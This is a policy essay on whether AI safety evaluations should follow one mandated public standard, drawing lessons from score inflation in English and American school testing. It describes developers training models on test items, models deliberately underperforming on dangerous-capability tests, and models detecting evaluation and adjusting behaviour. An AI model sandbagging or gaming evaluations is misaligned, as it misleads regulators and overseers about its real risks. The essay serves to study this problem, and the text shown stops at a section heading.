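# Should AI safety tests follow one required national standard when the questions are public?

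## What a single required AI safety test would be, and why people disagree about it

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run evaluations on a new model before they release it and publish some of the results. Government institutes and independent research groups run others, usually with the company's consent. The companies mostly decide which tests to run and how to run them. Governments are now considering a common mandated test, which is one set of evaluations that the law would require every covered developer to run or pass. Similarly, schools under a national curriculum end up preparing all their pupils for the same exams, and people who know what is in an exam will prepare for it. An AI developer can go further than a teacher by training its system on the questions themselves.

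### What the tests look like

In the essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it is likely to do). Some safety tests measure capabilities and others measure propensities.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could do serious harm if someone told it to. To test for hacking, for example, testers build a closed computer network, give the model the tools a human intruder would have, and tell it to reach a protected file. They repeat the run many times and count the successes, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter of deeplearning.ai, a company that teaches AI courses, described a real finding of this kind. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating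 systems without human help, and had shared the model with 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. About a month later, the US government said it would test leading models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before their release.

A behaviour test measures whether a system acts safely, so a high score is good. The testers might write 200 requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, and count how many it refuses. Some requests would be phrased plainly, and others would be wrapped in a story or a false excuse. Careful testers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get full marks.

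A developer that wants its model to look safe has a reason to cheat in opposite ways on the two kinds of test. It can train the model on the refusal test to raise its score, and let the same model do badly at hacking during testing.

### Curriculum, test and stakes

A school curriculum sets out what teachers are supposed to teach. The equivalent for AI safety is a statement of what a safe system must and must not do, and American politicians have begun to draft such statements. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write measurable standards for frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The standards would cover AI-enabled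 cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape secure testing environments. This list names subjects but includes no test questions.

Testers can't give a chatbot every possible request, so they choose a sample of items (single questions or tasks) and use the results to infer how it would respond to the rest.

The stakes of a test are the consequences of its score. A school test may determine a pupil's grade or whether a head teacher keeps their job. An AI test may determine whether a company can release its model, or it may have no consequences. Cantwell's framework sets high stakes, since it says no developer should release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, described the opposite situation, in which evaluators published alarming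 results, the companies released the models anyway, and everybody got used to it. In Leicht's view, each result without a consequence makes the next one easier to ignore. A test without stakes may therefore change nothing, but high stakes give people a reason to game the test.

Leicht also explains why a pass mark is hard to agree on. An evaluation typically finds that a model did something worrying under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, while sceptics focus on the conditions and point out that somebody had prompted the model to do it. Setting a legal threshold would require choosing between these interpretations of the same result.

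### Four choices inside one phrase

"Single mandated standard" sounds like one proposal. It bundles together four choices, and a government could make each of them separately.

Approaches to AI safety testing differ in whether every developer faces the same items under the same conditions, and in whether the law requires the test. Either is possible without the other. The European Union's code for AI developers imposes a duty to test without a common test, whereas China has a national standard for testing chatbots. The deeplearning.ai newsletter supports a common set of tests but opposes having the government impose it.

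A required test can also be public to different degrees. Learner drivers can read the rules of the road and know roughly what an examiner will look for, but not which streets they will drive down. An AI standard could likewise publish what it covers and keep the questions hidden. It could also reveal less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it. Testers can also combine public and hidden tests. When NIST's AI centre compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals, it used nine public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and one internal test.

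The last choice is whether the test stays fixed over time. Reusing the same questions lets a regulator compare this year's models with last year's. New questions make preparation for last year's test less useful, but they also make the comparison invalid, or at least harder to defend.

Training on the test means using its items, or close copies of them, to train the system. This requires that the developer has seen the items and that they stay in use long enough to be worth learning. It can happen without a law requiring the test, but such a law gives developers a stronger motive to do it.

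### Why a sample can be gamed

Suppose there are 10,000 distinct harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, and a certain model refuses 8,000 of them. If a tester draws 200 of the requests at random and keeps them secret, the measured refusal rate will fall within six points of the true 80 per cent about nineteen times in twenty. If the developer then sees those 200 requests and trains the model until it refuses them all, the score rises to 100 per cent. But if the training taught the model nothing about the other 9,800 requests, its true refusal rate has risen only to about 80.4 per cent. Nearly all of the gain is score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure.

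Some of the training will carry over to questions outside the test. A model that learns to refuse one recipe for a nerve agent will probably refuse a reworded version, and perhaps recipes for other poisons. But the score alone doesn't show how much carried over, because a model can reach 100 per cent through honest safety work or by memorising the items. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is the safe result, so a developer who knows the 200 hacking tasks can train the model to fail those and leave its other hacking skills in place.

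The British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Central bankers had found steady statistical relationships between the quantity of money and other parts of the economy, and had tried to guide policy by them. Goodhart observed that such a relationship tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

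The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed a related law in the 1970s from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. School tests were among his examples. Campbell thought they could be a useful indicator of what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but that they lose this value and damage the teaching when scores become its goal.

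That last clause is what Campbell adds to Goodhart's law, under which the refusal score stops being informative. It means the safety work may also get worse, because staff who might have looked for unlisted dangers spend their time on the listed ones. This shift of effort towards what is tested is called narrowing.

### The case for one measuring stick

Supporters of a common test can point out that companies already publish scores produced by different methods. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, OpenAI reported results on a subset of 477 tasks, while Anthropic moved to the full 500. Anthropic also averaged over 5 runs for one model, 25 for another and then 5 again. Readers compare the resulting percentages as if they were measured the same way. If developers measure safety this way, each with its own items and settings, nobody outside the companies can tell which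 of two models is safer.

The Euro NCAP programme has published crash-test ratings since 1997, giving car buyers in Europe a common measure of safety. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. In terms of the four choices, the scheme is common and public, but neither required by law nor fixed.

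The deeplearning.ai writers argue in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* that a standard set of tests, applied consistently to everyone, would be good for the industry, and that the market should produce it. They expect that a government test before release would slow American developers relative to foreign competitors, and that it might also help established companies bend the rules against rivals that release open-source models. Cantwell goes further and wants enforceable standards, which NIST would update regularly as the technology changes.

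The argument for a required test is mostly about who chooses it. A company that chooses its own test can pick one that its model passes and drop it when the model stops passing, without needing to game anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, that letting companies grade "their own homework" has a mixed record in many industries. A voluntary scheme also covers only the developers who agree to join, and the one with the most to hide has the least reason to join. On this view, a common test is better than a dozen private ones even if developers partly game it, because outsiders can at least see what every developer was measured against.

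### The case that any such test decays

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco call the problem a measurement trap, and they think AI makes it worse than it is in schools or business. A teacher has to study the exam, think of a way to prepare for it and carry it out. Teachers are busy and often stubborn, and many ignore even obvious shortcuts. They argue that no such person stands between an AI model and its test. Benchmark results feed into the reward signal that shapes the model in training, so the model adapts directly. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and for what purpose, and may then adjust their behaviour without being told to.

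The argument about the reward signal is strongest for a test that the developer can see and train on. Items that the tester keeps private cannot enter training directly, though a developer may still guess what they look like.

Cantwell would address decay by updating the tests regularly. Gasser and colleagues agree that worn-out tests need replacing but doubt that replacement is enough, because a harder benchmark helps only until developers optimise for it too, which leaves the regulator always one step behind. They would prefer every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows again that it still measures what it should. They would also have a standing body watch for signs of decay, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, top systems getting nearly the same scores, and scores that rise while real-world results do not.

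Gasser and colleagues also object to the idea of a single test. A model may improve sharply on one of safety, robustness and fairness while getting worse on another, and a combined score hides the decline. They therefore prefer several measures that check one another, even though regulators and the public would like one clear verdict. They describe measurement as unstable but still valuable.

Like the supporters, Brundage and colleagues distrust self-grading, but they worry that outside auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose standardising the process while leaving auditors free within it. Auditors would set their own metrics, change the scope when they found something odd, and protect their criteria against gaming. Their findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen soon for a system that changes weekly.

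They also doubt that testing a model is enough, however well it is done. Danger can come from weak security around the hardware or from poor decisions inside the company, and a model can do harm without being released to the public. So auditors would interview staff, read internal records and look at how the company trains its models. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and auditors at the low end still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

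## England's national curriculum and its tests

State schools in England have worked under a required common standard since the Education Reform Act 1988. The Act gave England and Wales a National Curriculum, which sets out what pupils should learn in each subject, and national tests to go with it. Kenneth Baker, then education secretary, had announced in 1987 that children would sit tests at 7, 11 and 14, before the GCSE exams at 16. According to *Testing and Assessment* (2008), a House of Commons inquiry report by the Children, Schools and Families Committee, Baker doubted that a curriculum alone would raise standards, and he expected regular tests to show teachers which pupils needed help. He also wanted parents to see the results. Most of the teaching profession hated that idea, so he put the duty to publish into law to make it harder for later ministers to drop.

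### How the tests became targets

The government published tables of secondary school results every year from 1992, and added English primary schools in 1996. As Burgess, Wilson and Worth describe in *A natural experiment in school accountability* (2010), newspapers used the secondary tables to rank schools, usually by the share of pupils who got at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C. Parents could choose between schools, and funding depended on pupil numbers, so a poor ranking could cost a school money. Inspectors also looked at the results.

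Ministers then set themselves targets. The tests at 11 place each pupil on a scale of levels, and level 4 is the standard expected at that age. In 1996, 57 per cent of pupils reached level 4 in English, and the government promised to raise this to 80 per cent by 2002. By then teachers, heads and ministers all had something to lose if scores fell, which is the situation Campbell's law describes.

### What schools could see

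Anyone could read the curriculum and last year's test paper, but nobody in a school was supposed to see the next one in advance. Tymms (2004), in *Are standards rising in English primary schools?*, describes how this worked for the tests taken at age 11. The Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), which ran the tests, produced two new sets of papers every year under tight security and kept one in reserve. External markers graded the scripts and returned them to the schools, which could use the old papers for practice.

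The exam boards that run GCSEs gave away more, offering sample questions with answers, detailed marking schemes and training sessions for teachers. Greg Watson, then head of the exam board OCR, told the MPs that giving pupils a few more clues helped an exam test what they could do, because with fewer clues it would partly test how well they had guessed the questions. He accepted that an exam could become too predictable. Warwick Mansell, an education journalist, thought this had already happened, and told the committee about two senior examiners who had taught teachers tricks for raising results.

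English schools therefore could not train pupils on the test itself, but they could train them on its close relatives.

### How much of the rise in scores was real

Between 1995 and 2000, the share of 11-year-olds reaching level 4 rose from 48 to 75 per cent in English and from 44 to 72 per cent in maths. Politicians presented this at home and abroad as proof that their reforms worked. Tymms, a professor of education at Durham University, checked the rise against ten other data sets covering nearly half a million pupils in total. Most of these data sets came from tests that carried no penalties for schools.

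To compare them, Tymms put both sets of results on one scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Official scores had risen by about 2 points a year in both subjects, while scores on the independent tests had risen by an average of 0.77 points a year in reading and 1.54 in maths. Over five years, the gains on the independent tests would have raised the share of pupils at level 4 to 58 per cent in reading and 64 per cent in maths. On these figures, score inflation accounts for 17 of the 27 percentage points gained in English and 8 of the 28 gained in maths.

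The English figure is probably too harsh. The official test covered writing as well as reading, and although Tymms found no independent tests of writing, the available evidence suggested that the gains in writing were real. The maths figure is less certain and could be too high or too low, because the independent maths tests disagreed with one another more than the reading tests did, and an international survey recorded no improvement in England. Tymms ran one of the independent testing projects, but the reading result does not depend on it because the other reading studies found much the same.

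The way test marks were converted to levels also contributed to the inflation. The papers were new every year, so someone had to decide how many marks earned a level 4. Until about 2000, the QCA matched each paper only to the one before, so small errors could accumulate. Researchers at the Cambridge exam board, working for the QCA, tested for this by giving the 1996 and 1999 papers to equivalent groups of children in Northern Ireland. They found that the 1999 English test was easier to do well on, by a little over a quarter of a level, but found no such change in maths. A separate comparison by the National Foundation for Educational Research, reported in *Proof of rising standards* (Budge, 2000), also found that the maths papers had stayed equally hard for four years.

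Around 2000 the QCA began to check each new paper against several earlier years, and the rise in scores almost stopped. Tymms thinks the new procedure largely explains why the rise slowed so suddenly. Coaching must also have raised scores, but it is impossible to tell from these data by how much. Older research estimated that getting used to tests was enough to add 3 to 6 points on the same scale. The independent reading gain over the five years was only 3.8 points, so even part of the "real" improvement may have come from practice at sitting tests.

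The Statistics Commission, the official watchdog on government figures, examined the dispute in *Measuring standards in English primary schools* (2005). It sided with Tymms, as BBC News reported, concluding that standards had risen somewhat but that the test scores had substantially overstated the rise. The education department replied that international evidence showed high and rising standards.

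The errors in setting level 4 matter as much to an AI regulator as the coaching does. A regulator who changes the questions every year needs a new pass mark each time, and the standard needed to pass in England seems to have fallen for years without anybody cheating.

### Lessons spent on the test

Campbell's law also predicts that tests will damage teaching, and the Children, Schools and Families Committee collected evidence of this. The QCA told the MPs that 68 per cent of primary schools employed extra staff to prepare pupils for the tests at 11, 78 per cent set extra homework, and more than 80 per cent held revision classes and used practice papers. In the second half of the spring term, 70 per cent of schools spent more than three hours a week on preparation. A head teachers' association cited a survey in which teachers of the oldest primary pupils spent nearly half their teaching time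 on test preparation for four months of the year.

Those hours replaced other teaching. When the QCA asked schools, 90 per cent of primaries and 79 per cent of secondaries said that national testing had narrowed what they taught. History, art, music and sport lost time to English, maths and science, and within those three subjects teachers concentrated on what was likely to be tested. School inspectors who looked at maths teaching for 14- to 19-year-olds found students who could pass the exams but could not apply what they knew to an unfamiliar problem. Many secondary schools mistrusted new pupils' results and tested the pupils again.

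The committee concluded that schools could raise their scores without pupils learning more, by coaching for the tests, narrowing what they taught and giving extra help to pupils just below a threshold. Schools had reason to give this extra help because they rose in the rankings when a pupil moved from just under level 4 to just over it, but not when a struggling pupil moved from level 2 to level 3. An AI standard with a single pass mark would reward the same behaviour, because a developer would gain most by working on the hazard closest to passing and leaving the worst one alone.

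Much of this evidence is testimony from people who disliked the tests. The QCA said that it had many anecdotes about teaching to the test but little systematic documentation. The survey figures are better evidence, but they measure how much schools prepared, not what pupils lost by it. The exam boards argued that teaching to a test does no harm if the test is worth teaching to, and the government said that children who read badly would struggle in every other subject. That defence is reasonable for reading, where the test resembles the skill. The schools minister, Jim Knight, told the committee that no pupil spent more than 0.2 per cent of their time taking tests, but the MPs fairly replied that the burden lay in the preparation.

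The committee blamed the number of purposes for which one test was used. Parents used it to see how their child was getting on, officials to judge the school, and ministers to track the whole country. Ken Boston, the head of the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, counted 14 purposes in all. The committee wanted the government to separate them so that schools would no longer have to put results above everything else.

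The government rejected the MPs' criticism in July 2008, as Public Finance reported in *Government dismisses MPs criticisms of school testing regime* (2008). At the time, the schools secretary, Ed Balls, was explaining to Parliament why that summer's results were missing. The contractor had failed to get the papers marked on time. Later that year Balls cancelled the tests at 14, but the tests at 11 continued.

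Cancelling a test does not seem to have led schools to use the time especially well. The Curriculum and Assessment Review's *Building a world-class curriculum for all* (2025), written by a panel the government appointed in 2024, found that the years from 11 to 14 get less attention than the GCSE years, and that pupils often progress more slowly in them than in primary school. The panel did not blame the end of the tests for this, but pointed out that it is hard to tell what is happening in those years without national results.

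### What happened when Wales stopped publishing

The best evidence that publishing results does some good comes from Wales. England and Wales both published tables of secondary school results from 1992 to 2001. In July 2001, the new Welsh government, which had just gained control of education, announced that it was abolishing the tables in Wales. That year's pupils had already sat their GCSEs, expecting their schools' results to be published as usual. The decision ended only the public comparison of schools. Welsh pupils still took GCSEs, inspectors still visited, and local officials still saw every school's results.

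Burgess and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. They measured how much GCSE results changed in Wales between the last pupils under the old system (2000 and 2001) and later pupils who had chosen their courses after the announcement (2004 to 2008). Then they subtracted the change in England over the same years to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. They paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 English schools that had similar results, poverty and funding, and adjusted for pupils' test scores at 14.

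Results improved in both countries, but more slowly in Wales. In the paired schools, the average pupil's GCSE total rose from 38.6 to 42.2 points in Wales and from 38.7 to 44.5 in England, where one point is one grade in one subject. After the adjustments, Welsh pupils' totals were 1.92 grades lower than they would otherwise have been, and the share of pupils with five good GCSEs was 3.4 percentage points lower. The loss in grades equals 0.23 standard deviations across schools, or 0.09 across pupils, which is large for a policy that costs almost nothing once the exams exist. Burgess and colleagues compare it to the effect of adding eight pupils to a class of 30.

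The loss was largest in the quarter of schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier scores, at 3.2 grades per pupil. In the top quarter it was too small to distinguish from zero. Schools with many poor pupils also fell further behind than schools with few. The researchers found no sign that abolishing league tables reduced the sorting of rich and poor children into different schools, although critics of the tables had expected at least that benefit. Burgess and colleagues' later journal article reports the same fall in results, and again no effect in the top quarter of schools.

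England replaced some vocational qualifications in 2005, two years before Wales did, which may partly explain why the gap between the countries peaked at 3.9 grades in 2006 and shrank to 2.0 by 2008. But in 2006 the new qualifications supplied only about 4 per cent of a typical English pupil's points, too little to explain the whole result. The researchers also looked at primary schools, because Wales had never published tables for those. Welsh primary results improved relative to England's over the period, so a general decline in Welsh education is an unlikely explanation, although the primary data are rougher.

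A harder objection is that the study measures success by the same exams the tables use to rank schools. English schools may have taught more, or they may only have coached harder. Burgess and colleagues reply that the share of pupils with five good passes, which newspapers used for their rankings, fell by about as much as the average GCSE score, which they did not use. This rules out the crudest gaming, such as working only on pupils near the five-pass line, but not coaching, since a pupil who has practised on old papers will do better on both measures. The researchers say they cannot tell what happened to anything GCSEs do not cover.

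Still, a GCSE grade is worth having, because colleges and employers ask for it. The tables probably did push weak schools to get more pupils through their exams. The effect was the same size whether or not schools faced local competition, so the main pressure may not have come from parents moving their children. The researchers suspect that schools feared public embarrassment. For AI, this is an argument for publishing each developer's results on a common test as well as requiring the test.

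### A secret test alongside the public exam

A second test that schools had no reason to prepare for could have shown whether English pupils had learnt more or only practised more. In 2004, Tymms described the ideal version, in which comparable groups of equally old children would answer an unchanged set of secret questions at a fixed point in the year. A sample would cost less to test than a whole year group. The questions would have to be secret because teachers who know what is in a test find it hard to keep that knowledge out of their lessons, even when they try.

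Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has run the National Reference Test in English and maths since 2017. Each year, a few weeks before the GCSEs, a sample of pupils in about 300 schools sit a short paper in one of the two subjects. Most of the questions stay the same from year to year, and Ofqual keeps them secret. Neither the pupils nor their schools get a result, so schools have nothing to gain by cramming.

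The test can detect real progress that the usual way of setting GCSE grades can hide. Exam boards try to keep grades steady by looking at how each year group did in earlier tests and expecting similar groups to get similar grades. That guards against the kind of drift Tymms found, but if every 16-year-old in the country became better at maths, the boards might ask for more marks for the same grade. Scores on unchanged secret questions would show the improvement, and Ofqual could then let more pupils get the higher grades.

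The reference test covers two subjects and does not produce results for individual schools, so it can check the exam system but cannot replace it. It also depends on questions staying useful for many years. School maths changes slowly enough for that, but a test for AI models can become too easy within months.

### The 2025 review and the new timetable

The Curriculum and Assessment Review, chaired by the education researcher Becky Francis, decided to keep most of the system. It found the curriculum reasonably broad up to age 16 and the tests largely sound. It kept externally marked exams as the main way of assessing pupils, partly because generative AI has made it harder to know who wrote coursework.

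The panel's sharpest criticism on breadth was of a performance measure, the English Baccalaureate, or EBacc. Since 2010 the government has published the share of pupils in each school who take a set list of academic GCSEs. The list fixes seven of the nine subjects a pupil usually takes, which leaves little room for art, computing or vocational courses. Entries have fallen since 2010 in every arts subject except art and design, though the panel said teacher shortages and other trends may have contributed. Ministers wanted 90 per cent of pupils to take the full set by 2025, but only 41 per cent did. The panel recommended dropping the EBacc but kept Progress 8, which compares pupils' results in eight subjects with those of pupils who started from the same level, and which gives them more choice of subjects.

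The panel found a small, clear case of a test distorting teaching in primary schools. At 11, pupils take a grammar test that reliably measures whether they know the terms for parts of a sentence. But teachers told the panel that they were spending too much time on grammatical constructions in isolation, at the expense of using them in writing. The panel proposed a different test with short writing tasks, so that preparing for it would involve some writing.

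It also thought that 16-year-olds sit too many exams. A typical English pupil spends between 24 and 31 hours in GCSE exams, compared with 16 in Ireland and 10 in Alberta, Canada, and the panel wanted that time cut by at least 10 per cent. For younger pupils, it proposed new tests in English and maths at about 13, to find gaps before GCSE courses begin. If trials go well, every school would have to use these tests, but the government would leave the scores out of its published data on schools. This would make them common and mandatory but low-stakes, in line with the 2008 committee's plea to separate the purposes of testing. In its comment on the *Final report of the independent Curriculum and Assessment Review*, the National Education Union objected that keeping the compulsory primary tests would still force schools to teach to them.

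Turning the review into lessons is taking years. In October 2026 Tes reported that the draft curriculum was late and that school leaders were frustrated (*National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'*). The government opened the consultation, *Education for all*, on 30 November (Department for Education, 2026). The proposals include scrapping the primary grammar test and cutting GCSE exams by three hours (Tes, *Curriculum and assessment reform*, 2026). Schools are due to start teaching the new curriculum in full in September 2028 (PE Scholar's guide for PE teachers, *Curriculum and Assessment Review Final Report*), more than four years after the government ordered the review.

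## American state tests and how score inflation was measured

The United States has no national curriculum, and each state chooses its own school tests. The federal government runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test on which almost nothing depends. Every few years, samples of pupils in each state sit its reading and maths papers, and no pupil or school gets a result. American researchers can check a state's scores against NAEP, whereas Tymms had to check England's against whatever independent data existed.

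In the late 1980s, a doctor named John Cannell collected state test results and found that nearly every state was reporting scores above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Some of the effect was innocent, because the "average" came from a sample of pupils who had taken the test years earlier, and later pupils could have improved on it. But when the testing researcher Robert Linn and two colleagues checked results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), those results did not confirm the full gains.

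### Two tests of the same subject

Researchers look for score inflation by comparing the high-stakes test with an audit test, a second test of the same subject with no stakes attached. They calculate how much the average score on each test rose between the same two years. To compare tests with different marking scales, they divide each rise by that test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If the average rose by 0.4 standard deviations on the state test and 0.1 on the audit test, three-quarters of the gain did not carry over to the audit test.

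The part of the gain that is missing from the audit test isn't necessarily all inflation. Pupils may have learnt something that the state's curriculum includes and the audit test leaves out. They may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, or the pupils in the second year may differ from those in the first. Low effort has little effect on the rise in audit scores, because it lowers the score in both years. The other explanations need checking case by case.

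### The district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this checking by giving their own tests in schools. Few districts wanted to take part. One pulled out weeks before the testing because it feared being identified, and the district they report on took part anonymously. It was a large, poor city district that published its schools' results on a commercial multiple-choice test. It used what the researchers call Test C until 1986 and Test B from 1987.

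The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, when pupils are eight or nine, and each 0.1 stands for a month of schooling. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of the old test and 3.7 in the first year of the new one. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3. Anyone following the published results would have concluded that the schools had declined and then recovered.

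In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored a grade equivalent of 3.83, about four months lower than on the identical test in 1986. Scores on the new test had meanwhile risen. Koretz and colleagues concluded that teachers were concentrating on content specific to whichever test counted.

Part of the drop in 1987 happened because the new test compared pupils with a more recent national sample, whose average was higher. But even after the researchers corrected for this, the median school's maths score in 1990 was about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

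A few weeks after the official test, the researchers also gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. If pupils had tried less when nothing was at stake, they would have done worse on it, but the scores stayed within a month of the official ones. The ethnic make-up of the average school had also barely changed since 1986, so a change in the pupils doesn't explain the result.

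The parallel form also shows the limits of replacing a test's questions, as AI researchers later did to check some of their benchmarks. Pupils did about as well on the new questions as on the official ones, although practice from the first test may have hidden a small drop. To expose the inflation, the researchers needed a differently designed test. Theirs covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Because this format was harder, they first used two other districts to work out how scores on the two tests corresponded. In the district under study, pupils scored seven months lower on it than on Test B in maths, and three months lower in reading. A regulator who wrote new questions for an AI test every year, always in the same style, could miss this kind of inflation.

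The reading results were less clear. The median reading score fell by eight months when the district changed tests and hardly recovered. By 1990, the median school did about equally well on both tests. The findings cover one grade in one district, and Koretz and colleagues called them preliminary.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case against high-stakes tests relies on an experiment with an unidentified district and unidentified tests. He attributes artificial score gains to lax security, which lets teachers see the questions early, rather than to the stakes. The anonymity is a weakness because nobody can repeat the study. But leaked questions are a poor explanation for why pupils did just as well on a parallel form, and researchers have since found similar gaps in named states.

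### Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its state test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and head teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay. The state released the questions after every sitting and wrote new ones for the next year, but the new tests closely resembled the old ones.

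Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the gains on the Texas state test with the state's results on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. More than half of the reading gain on the state test therefore did not appear on NAEP.

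Fourth-grade maths was an exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend, though their gains on the state test were even larger. In eighth-grade maths, Texas did only slightly better than the country as a whole.

Texas officials were also proud of narrowing the gap between white and minority pupils. On the state test, the gap between black and white pupils had shrunk a great deal, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have drilled hardest for the test. The test was also too easy for some pupils, who couldn't raise their scores any further, and this would have narrowed the gap in scores even if the gap in knowledge stayed the same.

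If some schools inflate their scores more than others, the test may also rank them wrongly. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these three tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation between schools' averages on the state maths test and on the other maths test was 0.02, so a school's rank on one was practically useless for predicting its rank on the other. The researchers did not choose the 20 schools to represent Texas, and they warn against assuming that the same would happen elsewhere. The possibility is still worrying for AI, because people can compare developers reliably when inflation raises every score equally, but not when it changes the order.

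The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas, George W. Bush, was a candidate. *RAND versus RAND*, an article in the journal Education Next, pointed out that the paper seemed to contradict an earlier study in which RAND, the same research institute, had praised Texas for its gains on NAEP. The earlier study adjusted for pupils' backgrounds when comparing states, and the two studies differ on how impressive the NAEP results were. That dispute doesn't affect the finding about inflation, because scores rose more on the state test than on NAEP in every comparison Klein and colleagues made.

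Kentucky tried to avoid the problem by writing a better test. Its test of the 1990s, known as KIRIS, asked for written answers and samples of classwork, and it resembled NAEP, so real learning should have shown up on both. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998), by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined the gains. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. In maths, the state gains were roughly four times as large as those on NAEP.

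When Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, the teachers attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. They had good reason to claim the opposite, which makes their answers more believable. Kentucky's experience counts against the English exam boards' defence of teaching to a good test.

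### Why predictable questions matter

Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak studied how score inflation happens in a 2014 paper on maths and English tests from three states. Each state publishes a long list of standards, or skills that pupils should learn, and a test has room for only some of them. Each state kept testing the same ones, so a few standards supplied a large share of the marks and others never appeared. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern and taught to it. The test writers may also have favoured skills that teachers would have emphasised anyway.

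A question can be predictable in its form as well as its subject. Suppose the standard says pupils should be able to find the area of a shape, and every year the test shows a rectangle on squared paper. A teacher who is short of time can teach the class to count squares. The pupils will get the mark without being able to work out how much carpet a room needs.

The earlier example of 200 harmful requests drawn from 10,000 assumed a random draw that the developer couldn't foresee. If the tester always draws the same few kinds of request, the developer needs to deal only with those kinds, even if each question is new and secret. Releasing old tests makes those kinds easier to identify, as in Texas. Announcing what will be on the test can still make sense when people would otherwise learn nothing, as the economist Edward Lazear has argued, but the score then measures performance only on the announced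 material.

Test writers repeat similar questions partly to keep scores comparable from year to year. Varying the questions more would make this harder for a state, and England struggled to keep its level 4 standard constant even with similar test papers.

### No Child Left Behind

In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which extended high-stakes testing to the whole country. States had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Schools had to meet rising annual targets, and those that kept missing them had to offer pupils transport to a better school and could eventually face a major restructuring. Schwartz (2026) recalls in *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?* that the law's goal was for every pupil to be proficient by 2014. But the law did not require a common test,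 so each state kept its own and decided for itself what "proficient" meant. The law also made states take part in NAEP as a condition of federal money for poor pupils, which gave every state an audit test.

Schools spent more time on the tested subjects. The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, surveyed school districts five years after the law took effect. It found that 62 per cent had increased the time for reading or maths in primary schools, and 44 per cent had taken time from other subjects or from breaks. The districts that made cuts took an average of nearly half an hour a day from lessons such as social studies, science, art and music. These figures are officials' own estimates.

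Narrowing can also happen within a tested subject, as it did in England. One of the researchers on the 1991 experiment recalls in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers spent no time on harder kinds of thinking.

### Teachers who changed the answers

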